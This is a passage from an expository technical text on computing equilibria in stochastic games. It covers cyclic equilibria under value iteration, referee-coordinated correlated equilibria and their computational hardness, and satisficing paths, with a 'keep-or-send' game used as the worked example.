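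The same method can't find the stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game. If its values start at zero, they never converge to the equilibrium values, whichever rule it uses to pick an equilibrium at each step. Even the correct look-ahead values aren't enough to determine the equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this kind there is another with the same look-ahead values at equilibrium but different equilibrium probabilities.

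Their experiments suggest that cycles are common but usually short. They generated 1,000 random turn-based games for each of several sizes, with γ = 3/4, and value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 phases in 99.99% of them. Nearly half of the games in which it didn't reach a stationary equilibrium had no pure stationary equilibrium. They also tested games in which both players chose in every state, with ten states and three actions each. In 26% of these games, none of the value iteration methods they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. A version that looked for cycles succeeded about 99% of the time.

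Cycles can be very long when γ is close to 1. Slides by Zinkevich and colleagues describe a game in which two players pass control back and forth until one of them quits. If player 1 quits, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 loses 2. If player 2 quits, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 loses 1. The cycle has four phases at γ = 2/3, eight at γ = 0.9 and 693,149 at γ = 0.999999.

Discounted games always have a stationary equilibrium, so cyclic equilibria are a convenience there. Without discounting, a game may have only cyclic equilibria, as in the three-player example that Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997) give in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*.

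### Letting a referee coordinate the players

If several players choose in the same state, each backward step needs an equilibrium of a one-shot game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard. The usual remedy is to add a referee who, in each state, draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player their part. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the referee and follow their own policy. A correlated equilibrium also requires that no player can gain by deviating after hearing the recommendation.

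Finding such a distribution for one step is a linear program with one unknown for each joint action, so ten players with two actions each give 1,024 unknowns per state. Solving these programs backwards in time gives a non-stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the referee's distribution depends only on the state and the time step.

If players must learn an unknown game, the number of samples they need depends on the kind of policy they will accept. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the number of samples V-learning needs grows with the largest action set of any one player, not with the number of joint actions, but the resulting policy depends on the whole history of play. The algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues also avoids dependence on the number of joint actions, and it returns a policy that depends only on the state and the time step.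 Its bound grows as H¹⁰S³/ε³ for H steps and S states. With ten steps, 20 states, two actions per player and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁷ episodes even without constants and logarithms, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

A referee doesn't remove the hardness if the policy must be stationary. In a turn-based game only one player acts in each state, so there is nobody to coordinate with, and a coarse correlated equilibrium gives the players the same incentives as a Nash equilibrium. The hardness results for turn-based games therefore apply to both. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) extends the hardness to two-player games in which one player alone controls the transitions but both affect the rewards. A referee can coordinate the players in these games, but finding an approximate stationary coarse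 correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete for any fixed γ ≥ 1/16.

The referee can also draw a complete joint policy just once, before play begins. Farina and colleagues point out that when one player controls the transitions, low-regret learning methods find an equilibrium of this kind efficiently.

An improvement loop can give a rough version of one. In the keep-or-send game, suppose the referee draws one of the four joint policies on the loop with equal probability. From a random start, player 1 expects 5.5 and player 2 expects 3.25. Player 1 could raise this to 5.75 by committing to "keep", and player 2 could likewise raise theirs to 3.5. Player 1 could get slightly more, about 5.85, by committing to send with probability 0.14. Neither player can gain more than 0.36 by committing to a policy.

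That limit applies only to stationary policies, pure or randomised, that a player chooses before play. Player 1 can do better by reacting to player 2's moves. One such strategy is to send once and then always keep, skipping the send if player 2 has already sent the game back. It gives player 1 an expected 6.56, because a single move reveals which policy the referee gave player 2. A referee who draws a new action at every step doesn't reveal information in this way.

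Whether an equilibrium holds can also depend on when the players learn their recommendations. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) let each player see their entire recommended policy before play. In their example, player 1 can stop with 5/4 or enter a second stage, where a referee picks with equal probability between an outcome worth 2 to player 1 and one worth 1. Entering is worth 3/2 on average, so player 1 should enter under the backward calculation. But if player 1 has already read the second-stage recommendation and it leads to the outcome worth 1, player 1 will stop instead.

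Anagnostides and colleagues fix the calculation by using only one-step equilibria in which a player expects the same payoff whatever the referee recommends, so reading ahead reveals nothing useful. In the example, the referee could always pick the outcome worth 2 to player 1. For n players, S states, H steps and at most A actions per player, their algorithm takes time S(AH/ε)^{O(n)}, which is polynomial for a fixed number of players but quickly becomes unusable as players are added.

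Correlated equilibria can be hard to compute even in games without states. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that approximating a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete when each player's strategies form a polytope, which can have too many corners to list. The backward method is efficient because it handles one state and one step at a time.

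### Satisficing paths

The last alternative keeps stationary Nash equilibria as the goal but relaxes the rules on which steps players may take. On a satisficing path, a player who is playing a best response must keep their policy, while any other player may switch to any policy, including a worse one. Several players may switch at once. Improvement paths in which one player moves at a time are satisficing paths, but so are many others. Bora Yongacoglu, Gürdal Arslan, Lacra Pavel and Serdar Yüksel proved in 2024 that every finite one-shot game has a satisficing path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium.

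The keep-or-send game shows why the extra freedom matters. If play starts at "keep, send", player 1 is playing a best response, so only player 2 may move.

1. Player 2 starts to send with probability 1/4 instead of always. Player 2 would do better still by always keeping, and player 1 would now rather send, so neither is playing a best response.
2. Both players may therefore move. Player 1 changes to sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 to sending with probability 5/12, which is the equilibrium.

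In the second step, player 2 raises its probability of sending from 1/4 to 5/12. In the short run, while player 1 keeps, this lowers player 2's value at state 2 from 1.71 to 1.04. A program that accepts only improvements would reject this move, even though it is the one that makes the equilibrium reachable.

We could write down this path because we already knew the equilibrium. A program that doesn't know it can let dissatisfied players pick new policies at random, where a player is satisfied if they are within ε of a best response. Each player needs to know only their own value and the value of their best response, so no coordinator is necessary. If players choose their probabilities from the multiples of 1/12, the keep-or-send game has 169 joint policies, so when both players pick at random they reach the equilibrium about once in 169 tries. With 20 states and two actions in each, there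 are about 2 × 10²² joint policies, and random search is impractical unless a large share of them are close enough to an equilibrium.
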